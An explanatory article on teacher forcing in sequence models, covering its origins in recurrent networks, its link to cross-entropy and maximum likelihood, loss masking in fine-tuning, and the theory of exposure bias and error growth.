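# Teacher forcing in sequence models, as a training method and as an objective for adversarial inputs

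## What is teacher forcing, and where did it come from?

In teacher forcing, a sequence model predicts each element of a sequence from the correct earlier elements instead of its own earlier outputs. The name comes from *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), a paper on recurrent networks, which are neural networks whose units feed their activity back into the network at the next time step. Language-model developers now use teacher forcing so routinely that many descriptions of training leave it out. Researchers can also use the same computation to search for inputs that make a chosen output probable, by keeping the model's parameters fixed and varying the input. Such an input is called adversarial if it is optimised to make the model behave in a way its developers did not intend.

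### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

Language models work on tokens, which are units such as words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model gives a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens form the prefix. To get the probability of a whole sequence y of n tokens, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with its own prefix:

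p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, p(y) = Π p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over sequences and involves no approximation. If the task has an input, such as a question or a sentence to translate, the input simply joins every prefix.

The table shows a half-trained model going through the sentence "The dog chased the ball" twice. In this example, each word is one token, and the model prefers "cat" to "dog" as the second word.

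| Position | Correct token | Prefix with teacher forcing | Prefix in free-running generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | (start) | (start) |
| 2 | dog | The | The |
| 3 | chased | The dog | The cat |
| 4 | the | The dog chased | The cat sat |
| 5 | ball | The dog chased the | The cat sat on |

The first two rows are the same in both runs. At position 2, the model has the prefix "The" and wrongly predicts "cat". The inputs differ from position 3. With teacher forcing, the training program scores the prediction at position 2, discards "cat" and supplies "dog" instead. In free-running generation, "cat" stays in the prefix and every later prediction depends on it.

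Suppose the model gives the five correct words, each conditioned on the correct prefix, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. By the chain rule, their product, 0.0018, is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. The teacher-forced pass therefore gives the exact probability of a given text, because the chain rule conditions each word on the correct prefix. The free-running pass shows what text the model produces when none is supplied.

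### Factorisation, training and generation

Teacher-forced training is distinct from the autoregressive factorisation and from free-running generation, though people often confuse the three because each goes through a sequence one token at a time. The factorisation combines the chain rule with a design decision to build a network that outputs a distribution over the next token for any prefix. It does not specify which prefixes the network sees in training. Teacher forcing uses prefixes from the data. Free-running generation happens when the model is in use and there is no correct text to copy from, so the model's outputs become its next inputs. Its simplest version, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token.

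A developer can train an autoregressive model on sequences it generated itself, which keeps the factorisation but drops teacher forcing. Anyone can also run a teacher-forced pass without training the model, to compute the probability it assigns to an existing text.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines the training and test errors for a model that always outputs the same token for a given prefix. Each example has a prompt X and a target sequence Z. The training error is the share of positions in Z at which the model, given X and the preceding tokens of Z, outputs the wrong next token. For the test error, the model starts from X and appends its own tokens until it has produced as many as Z contains. The test error depends only on whether the last of these tokens matches the last token of Z.

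If such a model predicts every token correctly from a correct prefix, its own output will match the target sequence, including the final token. After one wrong prediction, a match at the final token is no longer guaranteed. The model may recover and still produce the right final token, or it may continue from a prefix unlike any in its training data. Researchers use the term exposure bias for this mismatch between correct prefixes in training and self-generated prefixes in use, and for the errors it causes.

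### Jordan's networks

The practice of feeding outputs back as inputs is older than the name. Jordan (1986), in *Attractor dynamics and parallelism in a connectionist sequential machine*, wanted a network that could produce sequences of actions, with speech as the main example. Its plan units hold a constant vector p, which selects the sequence. Its state units hold a record of what has gone before, and its output units hold the current action. At step n the output is xₙ = f(sₙ, p), a function of state and plan, and then the state changes. In the version behind many of the simulations, each output unit feeds a state unit with weight one and each state unit feeds itself with weight μ, so that

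sₙ₊₁ = μsₙ + xₙ

When μ is between zero and one, older outputs contribute less to the state but never drop out entirely. Jordan rejected a state made of only the last few outputs, because if a sequence repeats a stretch of that length, the state is the same after each occurrence and the network can't continue differently.

The feedback weights stayed fixed during learning. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributes to an error, adjusted only the weights on the path from plan and state to output. Each time step became an ordinary association between an input vector and a desired output vector. Jordan saw little to gain from training the feedback weights too, since the path to the output could perform all the difficult computation.

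The same paper contains an early free-running test. Jordan trained a network with two output units to trace a square, then started it at points inside and outside the square. In both cases, the outputs moved back towards the learned path. Errors can therefore shrink in free-running use, at least in a small network with a cyclic task.

Jordan did not mention teacher forcing. Pearlmutter's later survey of training methods, *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks* (1990), treats Jordan's networks as a restricted class of teacher-forced networks. Their only feedback comes from the output units, so if the desired outputs replace the actual ones, no recurrent path is left and backpropagation through a single time step is enough.

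### The name, and the problem it solved

Williams and Zipser describe teacher forcing as already "frequently used" in the passage where they define it, which Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reproduces, and they do not claim to have invented it. Wherever a desired value d(t) exists for a unit, the network uses that value, which they call the teacher signal, in place of the unit's actual output y(t) in later computation. Pearlmutter explains that the method is called teacher forcing because the teacher forces the output units into the correct states while the network runs. The program has to measure the error before it replaces the output, because the replacement removes the error.

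Early in training, a network's outputs are bad. If they are used as input for the next step, the network spends the rest of the sequence in states that the correct sequence would never have led to. Machine Learning Mastery gives the example of a model that should begin with "Mary" but outputs "a". If "a" stays in the input, the model is off track and is penalized for each word that follows, which makes learning slow and unstable. Teacher forcing replaces "a" with "Mary" in the input, so the mistake doesn't carry over into later steps.

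Teacher forcing also simplifies the gradient, the set of derivatives used to adjust the weights during training. A desired value is a constant, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero, and the weights cannot affect later steps through a forced output. In a fully recurrent network, however, the hidden units have no desired values and still feed into one another, so training must still trace their effects through time.

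The early evidence that teacher forcing helped is limited. In a survey, Pearlmutter cites Williams and Zipser's report that it radically reduced training time, but adds that other researchers had difficulty with it in networks with more hidden units. The survey gives no figures for either claim.

If a network's only memory is its outputs, anything it must remember has to appear in the desired outputs. This is a problem for a network that traces a figure eight. At the crossing, the same pair of output values must lead first into one loop and later into the other, and a network that receives only its latest output cannot distinguish the two visits. Pearlmutter trained a network to draw the figure using ten hidden units with feedback among them. Feeding back several earlier outputs instead of one partly solves the problem, and the fading record in Jordan's state units works in a similar way.

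### Forcing without clock ticks

Overwriting an output at every step makes sense only if time comes in steps. Pearlmutter (1988), in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose units change continuously, and needed another construction. (The report bears the date 31 December 1988 and already credits the technique to Williams and Zipser, so the term was in circulation before their article appeared.) The idea is to give each output unit a "knob". Let Fᵢ be the rate at which unit i would change if left to the network, and add a forcing term fᵢ:

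dyᵢ/dt = Fᵢ + fᵢ

If the unit starts at its desired value dᵢ, and fᵢ always equals the rate of change that the desired path requires minus the rate Fᵢ, the unit follows that path exactly, whatever the weights are. Since the outputs are always right, they cannot supply the training error. Pearlmutter instead based the error on the amount of control exerted through fᵢ, summed over the whole run. This error reaches zero only when the unit no longer needs that control.

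This version shows that teacher forcing measures how far the network's next move departs from the correct one when it starts from a correct state. A small total means the network needs little correction while the corrections continue. Where it would drift without them depends on its dynamics away from the desired path, and this kind of training never covers those states.

At least one group of engineers wanted to close that gap during training. *Fast temporal neural learning using teacher forcing*, a patent on another continuous version, compares the method to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, where the parent should come along on the rides rather than stay at home and occasionally comment on the results. In the patented scheme, the network's dynamics change smoothly from those of the learning stage to those of the recall stage, when it runs without a teacher.

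### Real-time recurrent learning is not the opposite

In their 1989 work, Williams and Zipser derive real-time recurrent learning (RTRL) and describe teacher forcing as something to do to the network's outputs while such a learning algorithm runs. The work therefore doesn't support contrasting teacher forcing with RTRL, as some reference accounts do, or presenting it as an alternative to backpropagation through time, as Machine Learning Mastery does.

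RTRL and backpropagation through time are two ways to compute a gradient. Backpropagation through time runs the network forward over a sequence and then works backwards through it, usually from a stored history. RTRL moves only forward, so it doesn't need the length of the run to be fixed in advance. However, it must maintain the derivative of every unit's activity with respect to every weight. With n fully connected units, that makes n³ derivatives, and according to Pearlmutter, updating them takes on the order of n⁴ operations.

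Teacher forcing is a separate choice about which values the network passes on to its next step, and it can be combined with either method. RTRL also needs a teacher. Willamette University's course notes, *Real Time Recurrent Learning*, define the algorithm's error from target values dₖ(t) at the output units. In *Re: Help for RTRL?*, an August 1990 reply on a Usenet discussion group, Edwards (1990) passed on secondhand advice that teacher forcing was important when using RTRL, but admitted to not having implemented the algorithm.

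### From recurrent networks to transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no recurrence from one time step to the next. Its prediction at each position depends directly on the tokens up to that position, and a causal mask blocks the later ones. It resembles an older design, the output-feedback network, with a window that covers the whole prefix. When it generates text, a choice made at one step affects the next only through the chosen token, which is fed back as input. Teacher forcing supplies the correct tokens instead, which removes this last recurrent path.

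Teacher forcing lets a transformer compute its predictions for all positions of a training text in parallel, because every correct prefix is available from the start. Fully recurrent networks lacked this advantage, since even with forced outputs, the hidden units at step 10 depend on those at step 9. A transformer trained on prefixes it generated itself would first have to produce the tokens one at a time. Avoiding this sequential computation is probably a bigger reason for the method's dominance today than avoiding the unstable early training that troubled people in the 1980s.

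Yang and colleagues state as background that autoregressive models are, in practice, trained with teacher forcing. Their theorems use the term for a learning rule, a shift from its earlier meaning of overwriting the outputs of units. The rule chooses any transformer in the permitted class that reproduces every step of every training sequence from its correct prefix. For a simplified transformer with L layers and W parameters, a prompt of T tokens and T′ generated tokens, they prove that the number of examples this rule needs grows no faster than LW log((T + T′)W). No rule that learns from the same kind of data can do much better in the worst case. The result assumes that a perfectly consistent model exists and does not address how hard it is to find.

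Outside theory papers, teacher forcing can go unnoticed. In *llms are trained to assume their output is perfect*, a LessWrong post, the writer calls it an optimisation that "keeps surprising me" because it makes the training loss look unrealistically good. The post is about base models, which come from the first and largest stage of training. Reinforcement learning often follows, and it scores text that the model has generated itself.

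## Why is it combined with cross-entropy, and how does one training step work?

Teacher forcing determines which prefix the model receives at each position, but training also needs a loss to measure how bad each prediction was. Language models use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Teacher forcing also works with other losses. For example, a network that outputs coordinates, like the one Jordan trained to trace a square, needs an error based on distance. Cross-entropy suits models that output probabilities because the teacher-forced losses, added up over a sequence, equal the negative log-probability of the whole sequence.

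### From a product to a sum

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, start from the general definition of cross-entropy. It compares a correct distribution y over the vocabulary with a predicted distribution ŷ:

−Σ y[w] log ŷ[w], summed over every token w in the vocabulary

In language modelling, the correct distribution is one-hot, meaning it puts 1 on the token that comes next in the text and 0 on all the others. Every term in the cross-entropy sum is therefore zero except the correct token's, so the loss is −log ŷ, where ŷ is the probability the model gives that token. With natural logarithms, as in all the figures below, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605.

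Now take the logarithm of the chain rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

−log p(y) = Σ −log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of the whole sequence, and the right side is the cross-entropy loss summed over positions, with the correct prefix at each one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) defines teacher-forced training through this equality. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states it as an equivalence between teacher-forced training and maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The known guarantees for that method therefore apply to teacher-forced training.

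The equality holds only with correct prefixes. Suppose a training program scored "chased" after the model's own prefix "The cat" instead of after "The dog". The probability of "chased" given "The cat" is not a factor in the probability of "The dog chased the ball", so a sum containing it is no longer the log-likelihood of the training sentence. This is why lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur (2018) describe teacher forcing as emerging from the maximum-likelihood criterion. The two became so closely linked in the literature on recurrent networks that *Professor Forcing* (2016) gives teacher forcing as another name for maximum-likelihood training.

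The logarithm also keeps the numbers within a range that computers can handle. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of 0.1, their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for a computer's usual number formats. The summed loss is about 2,303, which those formats can easily represent.

### A worked example, and perplexity

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

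| Position | Probability of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Whole text | 0.1 (product) | 2.303 (sum) |

The mean loss is 2.303 / 3 = 0.768. Training programs usually report and minimise the mean, because the sum grows with the length of the text even if the model predicts every token equally well.

Exponentiating the mean loss gives the perplexity, here e^0.768 = 2.15. This equals the sequence probability, 0.1, raised to the power −1/3. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. A model that always split its probability evenly between two tokens would have a perplexity of 2, so this model is slightly less certain on average.

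Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing the perplexities of models that tokenize text differently. If a second model gave the same text the same total probability of 0.1 but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 10 to the power 1/6, or 1.47, which is much lower than the first model's even though it predicted the text no better. Perplexity is also measured with teacher forcing. The model always predicts from correct prefixes, so perplexity doesn't directly measure the text it would write by itself.

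### What the loss converges to

Training minimises the loss on a sample of texts. To see what it aims at, let q be the distribution those texts come from and p the model's distribution. Since −log p(y) = −log q(y) + log(q(y)/p(y)), averaging over texts drawn from q gives

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term, H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the texts themselves are. The second, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so lowering the average loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

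Take a single prefix after which the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time.

| Model's probabilities for tea and coffee | Average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |

The lowest possible long-run average loss is 0.611, so a loss above zero does not necessarily mean the model has something left to learn. The table also shows that an overconfident model can have a higher loss than one that has learned no preference, as happens with the model that leans too far towards "tea".

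*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) applies the same identity to one training pair at a time. Each pair's target distribution puts all its weight on the reference output, so its entropy is zero and the loss equals the KL divergence. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, even though each individual target is certain.

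The direction of the divergence matters because KL(q ‖ p) is an average over real texts. The penalty for giving almost no probability to a text that does occur has no upper limit, while the penalty for giving some probability to nonsense is small. If a model takes 1% of the probability of every real continuation at each position and gives it to nonsense ones, the average loss per token rises by only about 0.01. KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the model's own outputs, would penalise the nonsense much more heavily. Norouzi and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimises a divergence in this second direction, with q replaced by a distribution that favours high-reward outputs.

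### The gradient at one position

The last layer of a language model outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If token c is the correct one, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiate this with respect to one logit zᵢ. The second term gives exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ again. The first gives −1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. So

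∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − oᵢ

where o is the one-hot target. The gradient is simply the predicted probabilities minus the target.

If a model assigns probabilities of (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) to a vocabulary of three tokens and the first token is correct, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is (−0.75, 0.6, 0.15). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two, the second one most because its probability was highest. Changing the logits directly with a step size of 1 would give new probabilities of about (0.54, 0.33, 0.13) and reduce the loss from 1.386 to 0.624. In a real model, the optimiser can change the logits only through weights that also affect every other prediction, so it takes much smaller steps.

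The formula shows one advantage of cross-entropy over squared error. If the correct token has a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy gradient on its logit is −0.999, close to the largest possible magnitude. With a loss of (1 − p_c)², the gradient would be only about −0.002, because the softmax is nearly flat when a probability is close to zero, so training would barely correct the model's worst predictions.

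Each one-hot target assigns all the probability to one token, but averaged over every occurrence of the "tea or coffee" prefix, the targets become (0.7, 0.3). The average gradient is zero when the model's probabilities equal these frequencies.

Backpropagation carries this vector from the logits back through the layers to give a derivative for each weight. People who optimise adversarial inputs use it to carry the same signal back to the input instead.

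### One step in a transformer

A training step begins with a batch of token sequences. The program makes two copies of each and shifts one by a position, so that every input token lines up with the token that should follow it. 1cademy's *Teacher Forcing*, a short teaching page, describes the usual arrangement for models that read one sequence and write another: a start token goes in front of the input copy, the last token drops off, and the target copy finishes with an end token. For the sentence from the earlier example, this gives:

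| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (start) | The | dog | chased | the | ball |
| Target | The | dog | chased | the | ball | (end) |

In code, teacher forcing is just this shift. The program never feeds the model's outputs back in as inputs, so it doesn't need a step to overwrite wrong ones.

Because of the shift, the target at position 2, "dog", is also the input at position 3. Transformers pass information between positions by attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. If position 2 could attend to position 3, the model could copy the answer, which would make next-word prediction trivial, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington.

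The causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens. Before the attention scores become weights, the program replaces every score for a later position with minus infinity. Say position 2 has scores of 1, 2 and 4 for positions 1, 2 and 3. Without the mask, a softmax turns these into weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so most of the information comes from the token at position 3. With the mask, the weights are 0.27, 0.73 and exactly 0.

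Since every layer applies the mask, nothing after position t can influence the prediction at t, so the prediction is the same as if the text stopped there. One pass over a text of 1,000 tokens therefore yields the same 1,000 predictions as 1,000 separate passes over its prefixes, each with its own correct answer.

The program then takes the cross-entropy at every position, averages the values and runs backpropagation once. The prediction of "ball" uses vectors that the model computed at "dog" and "chased", so its loss also changes how the model processes those earlier words, though the tokens themselves stay fixed. The optimiser then adjusts the weights, and the next batch begins.

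### Leaving the prompt out of the loss

Developers use the same procedure in supervised fine-tuning, where they continue training a model on prompts paired with good responses. They usually make one change, which is to count the loss only on the response. With a second mask m, equal to 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

This loss mask determines which predictions count toward the loss. It is separate from the causal mask, which determines which tokens a prediction can use. The prompt stays in the prefix, so it still influences every response token. In *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective and changes only this mask, so that the prompt serves purely as conditioning.

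The probability of a prompt x and response r together is p(x) × p(r | x), so the full loss is −log p(x) − log p(r | x). Masking the prompt removes the first term. Minimizing the second term is still maximum likelihood training, but for responses given prompts.

Masking the prompt can change the mean loss considerably. If a prompt of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, comes before the three-token text from the worked example, the mean loss is still 0.768 with the prompt masked but 1.727 with it included. In the second case, more than four-fifths of the total loss comes from the prompt, which the model will never have to write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for masking: loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal, and it can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them.

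Because masking changes what a model learns, inconsistent masking can also confound an experiment. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in Bangla, compares models trained on answers alone with models trained on worked solutions, and uses the same response-only masking for both groups. If it had masked the prompt for only one group, a difference in results could have come from the masking rather than the worked solutions.

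The mask can also exclude text outside the prompt. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) includes bad responses in its training examples, each followed by a tag marking it as unverified. The mask is 0 for the bad response and 1 for the tag, so the model learns to label the response without learning to write it, even though the response is part of the correct prefix for the tag. The paper averages the loss over all unmasked tokens in a batch, so a response with 300 unmasked tokens carries 100 times the weight of a response with three.

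### What a recurrent network or sampled outputs would cost

A recurrent network can use the same shifted sequences and the same loss, but if its hidden units at one step feed into those at the next, it must process the text in order. A text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 successive updates, and backpropagation goes through them in reverse. A transformer with 30 layers needs 30 successive stages, whatever the length of the text. The drawback is more total work, since the number of pairs of positions that attention compares grows with the square of the length. But parallel processors can handle many pairs at once, whereas they have to compute the recurrent updates one after another.

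A transformer would lose this advantage if it trained on its own sampled tokens, since generating 1,000 of them takes 1,000 successive passes. Sampling also blocks the gradient. Because tokens are discrete, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally switches it to another. The derivative of the choice is therefore zero or undefined, so backpropagation cannot trace an error at token 10 to a bad choice at token 4. Teacher forcing takes the tokens from the data, so there is no choice to differentiate.

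Reinforcement learning gets around the blocked gradient by estimating it. The program samples whole outputs, gives each a reward, and raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to its reward. Norouzi and colleagues note that the estimates are very noisy, the distribution to sample from keeps changing as the model learns, and rewards are often too rare to learn from. In an extreme case, the reward is 1 for an exact match with a three-token reference and 0 for anything else. An untrained model that samples uniformly from 50,000 tokens would match the reference about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. The cross-entropy loss gives a useful gradient on the first attempt because it is computed from the reference, so the model doesn't have to sample the reference first. According to Norouzi and colleagues, all earlier attempts to train models for structured outputs with rewards in this way had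 started from a model trained by maximum likelihood.

Some researchers avoid the discrete choice by feeding back a continuous vector instead of a token. Gradients can then flow through the whole chain, but its steps must still run one after another. According to *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026), n such vectors require n + 1 successive passes, with every intermediate result held in memory for backpropagation.

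### One reference wording

The loss takes little compute because it compares the model with a single text, but this is also its main limitation. As Norouzi and colleagues put it, "all negative outputs are equally wrong". If the reference is "The dog chased the ball", the sentence "The dog ran after the ball" gets no credit for having the same meaning. If the model gives 0.2 to "pursued" and 0.2 to "purple" at the third position, the gradient on both logits is 0.2, so training pushes both down equally.

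Over a whole dataset, this is less severe than it sounds. The lecture notes *Large Language Models* (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024) point out that when the same prefix appears often enough with different next tokens, the model learns their distribution. "Pursued" will get its share of the probability if writers use it. But long prefixes rarely occur twice, so for most positions in a training text, the model sees one continuation and must infer the alternatives from similar contexts elsewhere. Fine-tuning on a few thousand prompts with one response each provides far fewer of those contexts.

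One remedy is to train on altered versions of the reference. Norouzi and colleagues sampled outputs from around the correct one, with closer variants more likely. They measured closeness by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two sequences. This is still teacher forcing, because the model makes each prediction from a prefix of the altered text. The method improved on ordinary maximum likelihood in speech recognition and machine translation, and it worked best when training rarely used the original output. But edit distance doesn't account for meaning, so replacing "chased" with "purple" counts as one substitution, the same as replacing it with "pursued".

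Label smoothing, another remedy, takes a little of the target probability from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. This makes the model less confident in the reference but doesn't favour good alternatives over bad ones. Fahes and colleagues included it as a baseline when they fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on four sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 41.5% on one set, GSM8K, and the differences on the other three were within the variation between runs.

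The loss also gives every token in the average the same weight. In a worked solution of 200 tokens, the final number may be a single token, so it gets half a percent of the weight even if the whole answer depends on it. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the reference is true, so raising the probability of a false sentence in the training data lowers the loss just as it would for a true one. Jurafsky and Martin observe that this kind of training cannot enforce correctness in the model's output.

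## Should errors be expected to grow when the model runs on its own output?

Exposure bias stems from a mismatch: the model sees correct prefixes during training but its own output during use. This mismatch does not necessarily make its predictions worse. For example, the model may predict the next word just as well after generating "The cat" as it would after the correct prefix "The dog".

Longer outputs also contain more errors simply because they have more tokens. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong after correct prefixes will make about two errors in 200 tokens and 20 in 2,000, even if its mistakes never affect its later predictions. Exposure bias adds to this only if earlier errors make later ones more likely. People often confuse these two effects when they argue about error growth.

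### The compounding argument

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the best-known argument for expecting errors to accumulate to a 2023 post by Yann LeCun. If each token is wrong with independent probability e, the probability that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. With e = 0.01, the probability of an answer with no errors is about 0.13 at 200 tokens and 0.00004 at 1,000 tokens.

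The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't involve feedback. If errors are independent, a wrong token 49 has no effect on token 50, so correcting each mistake before the model continued would not change the result. The argument is about length, and it predicts failure only if a single wrong token ruins the answer.

Assuming that token errors are independent is also unrealistic. A model that picks the wrong formula early in a solution may write a page that is consistent with that formula. Arbuzov and colleagues describe this pattern as fluent but wrong continuation, in which errors cluster. At a given average error rate, clustering makes flawless answers more common. If each block of ten tokens were either all right or all wrong, a 1% error rate would give a 200-token answer a 0.18 probability of containing an error, compared with 0.87 if token errors were independent, but the answers that did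 go wrong would contain more wrong tokens.

Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the assumption that every token is equally risky. They propose that k "key" tokens depend on distant context or on knowledge and have an error rate e_key, while the rest have a much lower rate e_non:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Unequal error rates do not by themselves make a flawless answer more likely. Suppose 18 of the 200 tokens are key and account for both of the expected errors. Each key token then has an error rate of 0.11, and the probability of a flawless answer is 0.12, slightly lower than before. The improvement has to come from the number of key tokens, k, growing more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. The table shows the probability of a flawless answer if e_key is 0.05 and the other tokens are always right.

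| Number of key tokens | 200-token answer | 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| Square root of the length | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Always 18 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than the length and may level off. But they cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays constant as texts get longer, the first row applies and the decay is still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The model therefore shows that exponential decay is avoidable, but it does not establish which row describes real systems.

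The compounding argument also needs a definition of a wrong token. With the earlier 70–30 split between "tea" and "coffee", a perfect model that samples its answer will differ from a reference drawn from the same split 42% of the time without making any mistake. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that programs with different variable names can satisfy the same specification. An error rate measured against a single reference can therefore greatly overstate the chance of a bad answer.

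Finally, the formula counts an answer as a failure even if the model corrects itself in the next sentence. Arbuzov and colleagues regard such corrections as routine in current models. They also cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. This gain shows that different attempts go wrong in different places, but it is weaker evidence that models recover from errors within an attempt, because the vote happens after the attempts are finished.

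Recovery also depends on the task. Majumdar measures how strongly output positions depend on each other, pair by pair. Accumulated error has an upper bound if the dependence is short-range and a lower bound if it is long-range. Majumdar gives code as an example of short-range dependence, which is debatable, since a function defined on the first line may be used on the last.

### Where the square of the horizon comes from

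Imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded behaviour, has a more careful theory of these errors. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Teacher forcing is behaviour cloning in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token and the expert is the source of the training text. The number of steps is called the horizon, H.

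Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the classic result on how cloning errors grow in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) states it for a learner that makes mistakes at an average rate of ε per step in the states the expert visits. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total loss over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε.

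One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake. Over H steps along the expert's path, the probability of at least one mistake is at most Hε. The other factor comes from the cost after a mistake, when the learner may be in a state the expert never visited. The training error gives no information about the learner's behaviour there, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most H.

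The next table shows how much error growth depends on that assumption. The learner makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step while on the right path, and every step off the path counts as wrong.

| After a mistake | Expected wrong steps in 100 | Expected wrong steps in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher puts the learner back at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The learner returns with probability 0.2 per step | 0.5 | 1.0 |
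| The learner never returns | 4.9 | 18.8 |

Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the errors in the first two rows and nearly quadruples them in the third. Mistakes can therefore affect later steps without causing quadratic growth, as long as the learner can recover.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so no proof can remove it from the general bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning* gives an example from sequence prediction in which a model trains with the correct previous output as input. Its expected number of mistakes in use is

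H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.01 and H = 200, this comes to 76, compared with two when the inputs are correct. The formula fits a binary sequence in which the model works out each symbol from the one before. A mistake makes every later symbol wrong until another mistake flips them back.

### How the log loss can avoid the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the dependence on H can disappear if the learner minimises the log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss of language modelling. They assume that the model class is well specified, meaning that one of the models training can choose from matches the expert exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model then satisfies

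D²(P̂, P*) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The symbols have these meanings:

- P* is the expert's distribution over whole sequences, and P̂ is the trained model's distribution when it runs freely.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance, D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², summed over all sequences y. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no sequence in common.
- Π is the set of models that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of models in it.
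- n is the number of training sequences, not tokens.
- δ is the probability that an unlucky sample of training data makes the bound fail.

With a million candidate models, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0037, whether each sequence has 20 tokens or 20,000.

The guarantee does not depend on H, the number of tokens in each sequence, because teacher-forced training is maximum likelihood estimation with each whole sequence as a single observation. The guarantee for maximum likelihood estimation depends on the number of observations and the number of candidate models.

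This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The learner and the expert have the same prefix until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree somewhere is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions. Ross and Bagnell bound this probability by Hε, which overcounts when the mistakes fall in the same few sequences. Foster and colleagues bound it directly.

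The gap in expected reward between the expert and the learner is at most 4R × D², where R is the largest total reward a sequence can earn. If a grader marks the whole answer right or wrong, R is 1 and the bound has no factor of H. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H, so the bound grows linearly with H.

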